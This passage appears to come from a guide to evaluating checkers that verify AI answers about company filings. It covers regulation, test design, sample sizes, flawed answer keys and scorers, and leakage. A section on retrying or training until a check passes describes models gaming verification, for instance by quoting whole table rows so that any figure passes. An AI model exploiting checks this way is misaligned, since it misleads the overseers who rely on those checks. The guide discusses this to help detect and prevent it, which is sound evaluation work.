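Auditors of company accounts work under stricter standards that do not apply to an analyst reading a 10-K. Accounting Today's opinion piece *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk* argues that autonomous AI cannot satisfy two standards of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator: AS 1105 on evidence and AS 1000, which covers professional scepticism. The PCAOB's acting chair warned in December 2025 that over-reliance on AI threatens auditors' scepticism.

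The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include human oversight. Guo and colleagues write that these duties apply to high-risk financial AI from August 2026, but a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

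Answering questions about company filings probably does not count as high-risk under the Act. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives recruitment, emotion recognition and credit scoring as examples of Annex III uses, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, adds biometrics, education and critical infrastructure. Credit scoring is the closest of these, but in the Act it refers to the creditworthiness of people, not companies. A bank that used the same system to assess an individual borrower would need to reconsider whether that use is high-risk.

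Companies that provide or use AI systems, including ordinary ones, must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Training for a team that reviews flagged answers could include practice on cases where the checker is wrong.

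## Measuring whether the checks work

A team that plans to rely on a checker should first test it on the team's own questions. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for false statements in model output, argues that a published score depends on both the checker and the test set. The same checker can score very differently on another model's answers or another kind of filing.

### A test procedure

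1. Collect real answers. Take a random sample of users' questions, with the current model's answers, including refusals. Generate each answer only once, so that every checker judges the same ones.
2. Freeze the evidence. Save the filings, the tagged data and the retrieved passages. Zhu and colleagues identify their 2,163 documents by a hash, a short code that changes if the list of documents changes.
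3. Label each answer by hand against the filing as correct, wrong or undecidable, and record the cell that settles it. Two people should do this separately, before they see any checker's verdict.
4. Run every checker on every answer with the same evidence. Add a baseline that accepts everything.
5. Count accepts, rejects and abstentions separately for correct and wrong answers, and for each type of question.

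Testing two checkers on the same answers makes the comparison much more precise, because only the cases where they disagree can show which is better. In Panda's test of 105 sets of statements, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 disagreed on 41, all of them error-free sets that GPT-4.1 flagged and Claude correctly passed.

An evaluation should report false accepts, false rejects, abstentions and the release rate together, because a single score can hide the tradeoff between them. Guan and colleagues also report decision accuracy, the share of accepts and rejects that are right. On the agent answers, FinVerify's decision accuracy was 70.3% and the LLM judge's was 62.9%, but FinVerify released fewer than half as many correct answers as the judge.

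The sample also needs enough correct answers. A program that flagged every statement set in Panda's full collection would be 97.8% accurate, because nearly all of them contain an error. The proportion of wrong answers in the sample also changes the share of flags that are real errors. In Tesseract Academy's page search, that share was 93% for a set-up that got 78% of its answers wrong and 21% for one that got 11% wrong.

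Some test questions should have no answer in the filing, to show whether a checker accepts a correct "not reported". Zhu and colleagues included 16 such questions, about deferred pay at companies whose proxy statements had no deferred pay table.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose a checker accepts $n$ answers and none turns out to be wrong. If the true error rate among accepted answers is $r$, and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

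$$(1-r)^n.$$

At an error rate of 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at $n = 299$, where it is 4.95%. A team therefore needs 299 accepted answers without an error to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. For an error rate $r$, the required number is roughly $3/r$, which is the source of the rule of thumb for audits given earlier. If the sample contains any errors, the team needs a larger sample to make the same claim.

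| Error rate to rule out | Accepted answers needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

On FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted 34 of GPT-5.5's answers, all of them correct. By the formula, the true error rate among accepted answers could still be as high as 8.4%. Hall and colleagues give a two-sided interval for precision of 89.7% to 100%, which allows an error rate of up to 10.3%. A checker whose accepted answers were wrong 5% of the time would still accept 34 answers without an error about one time in six.

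The reported rates imply that VeriFin accepted or rejected 47 of the 67 answers but that Hall and colleagues scored only 45 of those decisions, apparently because they could not determine whether the other two answers were correct. If VeriFin accepted both and both were wrong, its precision would fall from 34 of 34 to 34 of 36, or 94.4%. A test report should include this worst case whenever some labels are missing.

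Together, the six answering models had 138 accepted answers, none with an error. This would lower the limit to about 2.1% if the answers were independent, but all six models answered the same 67 questions. If VeriFin has the wrong formula for one question, it could make the same mistake on several models' answers, so these 138 answers are weaker evidence than answers to 138 separate questions would be.

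The same problem affects related questions. Claude Opus 5.5's figures for the group questions on Form 13F passed the binding check for 48.5% of 103 claims. Treating the claims as independent gives a range of about 39% to 58%. Zhu and colleagues had only nine groups, and when they resampled whole groups, the range widened to between 29% and 68%.

At VeriFin's release rate of 34 in 67, getting 299 accepted answers requires labelling about 590. At ten minutes each, the labelling would take 98 hours.

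Measuring error recall, the share of wrong answers a checker catches, requires a test with enough wrong answers. VeriFin accepted 560 of GPT-5.5's 600 answers on XBRLFiling, and all 560 were correct, but the model got only three of the 600 questions wrong. Releasing all 600 answers unchecked would have given 99.5% precision. VeriFin caught all three errors, but that result is consistent with a true recall as low as 37%.

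A checker has to catch 59 out of 59 wrong answers to show that its recall is above 95%. If the model gets 2% of answers wrong, a random sample would need about 2,950 answers to contain that many. Evaluators can label fewer answers by sampling more heavily from those most likely to be wrong, then weighting the results to match the original mix. Zhu and colleagues did this for an analyst's review of their scores, drawing 60 passing and 60 failing claims for each model.

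Each type of question also needs enough answers of its own. Here is how an invented test of 600 answers might look:

| | Filed figures | Ratios | Restated figures | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | 150 | 50 | 600 |
| Correct, accepted | 340 | 90 | 12 | 442 |
| Wrong, accepted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, rejected | 15 | 15 | 8 | 38 |
| Wrong, rejected | 17 | 12 | 6 | 35 |
| Abstained | 28 | 32 | 24 | 84 |
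| Release rate | 85% | 61% | 24% | 74% |
| Highest plausible error rate among accepted answers | 0.9% | 5.1% | 22% | 1.1% |

The overall limit of 1.1% comes mostly from the filed figures and may not hold for restated ones. The checker also made no false accepts on restated figures, but it accepted only 12 of those answers, which is too few to support automatic release. The team could release answers about filed figures now and send those about restated figures to a person until it has labelled more of them.

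### Errors in the answer key

Many teams start with a public test set because it comes with reference answers, but those answers need checking too. FinanceBench's public files give each reference answer twice, once with the question and once with the models' results. Tesseract Academy compared the two versions for the 51 questions where both are single numbers, and 15 disagreed by a factor of exactly 100. All 15 questions ask for a percentage. For example, one file has "1.9%" and the other has 0.019.

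A program that takes its answer key from the results files would mark a correct "1.9%" as wrong, and would then count a checker's correct acceptance of it as a false accept. Correcting the key is better than accepting any answer that differs from the key by a factor of 100, which would fix this problem but also hide real scale errors.

The page numbers have a similar defect. They start at zero, so anyone who treats the first page as page 1 will fetch the page before the right one. That would invalidate a test of whether a figure appears on the cited page.

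Labels can also be based on different criteria from the checker's. FinanceBench's reviewers sometimes marked an answer correct because its overall judgement was right, even though its figure differed from the reference. If a check on figures correctly flags that figure as wrong, the flag counts as a false alarm. On the 51 questions whose reference answer is a single number, the page search caught 72.5% of errors, compared with 57.4% overall.

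Ambiguous questions are harder to fix. *FinInteract* (2026) tested questions whose obvious reading was not the one the user intended. GPT-4o scored 37.0% when the answer key used the obvious reading and 12.1% when it used the intended one. A key that accepts only one answer can therefore mark a well-sourced answer to the wrong question as correct. The people labelling the answers should list every reasonable reading. If the question doesn't settle which one applies, they should treat abstention as the right verdict.

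### Errors in the scorer

NumTrace shows how much a faulty scoring program can distort results. Its scorer first gave Claude Opus 5.5 a binding pass rate of 70.8%. Zhu and colleagues examined a sample of 224 failures and found that the scorer had caused 172 of them. After they fixed 18 kinds of fault, such as misreading periods written in ordinary words and counting refusals as missing answers, the pass rate for the same answers rose to 93.8%. In a new sample of 78 failures, the scorer had caused only two.

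They then froze the scorer, and a financial analyst reviewed 360 claims from the three models. The table gives the share of claims that passed on binding, weighted to represent all scored claims.

| Answering model | Scorer | Analyst | 95% range for the analyst's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 86–98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 89.7% | 80–95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.0% | 80.7% | 71–88% |

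The scorer agreed most closely with the analyst on Claude, the model whose answers Zhu and colleagues had used to debug the scorer. It ranked GPT slightly ahead of Claude, while the analyst ranked Claude ahead. The ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a scorer tuned on one model's answers may be less accurate on another's. The analyst also saw labels from two language models before deciding, which could have influenced the result.

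Reading only the failures, as in the first round of debugging, finds correct answers that the scorer marked wrong but misses wrong answers that it marked correct. A team should therefore also read a random sample of passes. In the analyst's review, about 5% of the claims that passed on binding should have failed.

Having a second programmer rebuild the answer key tests only whether the code follows the written rules. A programmer working from Zhu and colleagues' rules alone got the same result for 443 of 444 items. This shows that the code follows the rules, but the rules could still be based on a misreading of the filings.

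### Inserted errors and natural ones

Inserting errors into correct answers takes much less effort than collecting errors a model makes on its own, but inserted errors may be easier to catch. Suppose a tester raises Alder Pumps's 2025 revenue by 5%, from $500 million to $525 million. The income statement doesn't contain 525, so searching it for that number catches the error. A model is more likely to copy the 450 from the next column, and the same search would miss that error. The format of inserted figures can also make them easy to spot, which is why rounding them lowered Claude Sonnet 4's recall in FinVerBench.

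*HalOmi* (2023), a study of machine translation, compared error detectors on ordinary translations and on translations from a deliberately disturbed model. It concluded that results from the disturbed model probably do not apply to ordinary errors.

*HalluPeer* (2026) had more success detecting false statements in scientific peer reviews. It trained a detector only on inserted errors, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 genuine errors. The detector caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the cases without an error. Those roughly 250 false alarms meant that only about 7% of its flags were correct. Because the test included only 20 genuine errors, the true recall could be as low as 86%.

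Belikova and Rykov describe an intermediate method, in which the tester makes the task harder and lets the model make its own mistakes. For filings, the tester could remove the right page from the search results or supply the previous year's report. However, the test overstates how often that kind of error occurs.

Evaluators can sensibly estimate error rates from unaltered AI answers and use inserted errors to test rare cases, such as a wrong currency. They should report the two sets of results separately, because an average would not accurately describe either set.

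### Leakage from the test into the checker

*Leakage* occurs when information from the test has shaped the checker, so the score partly measures how well the builders knew the test. For example, VeriFin's registry has 59 entries for financial measures, and Hall and colleagues state that 19 are specific to FinanceBench. On questions the builders hadn't prepared for, VeriFin would probably find a formula less often and abstain more. Leakage also affects VeriFin's main test and FinVerify's results on the agent answers, as described earlier.

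To avoid leakage, a team should split its labelled answers before anyone reads them. It can use one part to write rules and set thresholds, and should keep the other unread until the checker is final. All questions about one company should go into the same part, because a rule written for Apple's 2024 report will usually work on its 2025 report too. Filings published after the checker was finished are an even better test.

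The closed part becomes a less reliable test each time the team looks at it. If the team finds five false accepts there and writes rules to fix them, the checker will score better on a second run over the same answers, even if it hasn't improved on new ones.

### Retrying or training until the check passes

A checker that does well in tests on ordinary answers may do worse once a system starts optimising against it. When a model retries until its answer passes, the process selects for any answer that passes, including those with errors the checker misses.

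In their programming study, Stroebl and colleagues measured how often wrong programs passed the ordinary tests by running a larger, hidden set of tests on the programs that had passed. The more attempts a model had, the more often the passing programs were wrong, because the later passes came mostly from hard problems. One faulty program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

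Weaker models also produced more of these false passes, which only the hidden tests could detect. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried.

Retries had a similar effect on some models in the earlier study of quotation checks on filings.

Training could make the problem worse, because each round makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to exploit weaknesses in the check, although they did not test this. For example, a model rewarded whenever its quotation contains the figure in its answer might learn to quote a whole table row, because any of the four figures in a four-column row would then pass.

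A team should hold back one check and never use it to reward the model or trigger a retry. Suppose the held-back check compares answers with the tagged data. Before training, 80% of answers pass the quotation check and 78% match the tagged data. After training, the figures are 95% and 79%. Almost all of the gain on the quotation check then comes from answers that pass it without being right.

A check held back for measurement should fail in different ways from the one in use. It stops being independent if the team uses it to choose between versions of the model. Holding back a strong check also leaves users without its protection. Labelling a random sample of answers by hand avoids this problem, because every automatic check can stay in use.

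### When to test again

| What changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| The answering model, its prompt or the search system | New answers with new labels, because the errors will be different |
| The checker, or a language model inside it | The saved answers first, then new ones |
| The type of filing | A separate sample of that type, large enough to support its own limit |
| The dictionary of tags or a reporting rule | Filings from before and after the change |

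Panda recommends retesting after a change in reasoning settings or in the service used to reach a model, even if the model's name stays the same.

Saved outputs help isolate the effect of a change. Guan and colleagues saved every response from FinVerify's language model. When they added rules, they reran only the rules, using the saved responses, so any difference in the verdicts had to come from the new rules.

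A new dictionary of tags can cause failures that are easy to miss. If it splits one tag into two, an old lookup may find nothing, which makes the checker abstain, or find only part of the amount, which makes it reject a correct answer. The team can watch for these failures without labelling any answers. If the checker normally abstains on 10% of answers and the share jumps to 25% soon after companies adopt a new dictionary, somebody should inspect the lookups before the next scheduled test.
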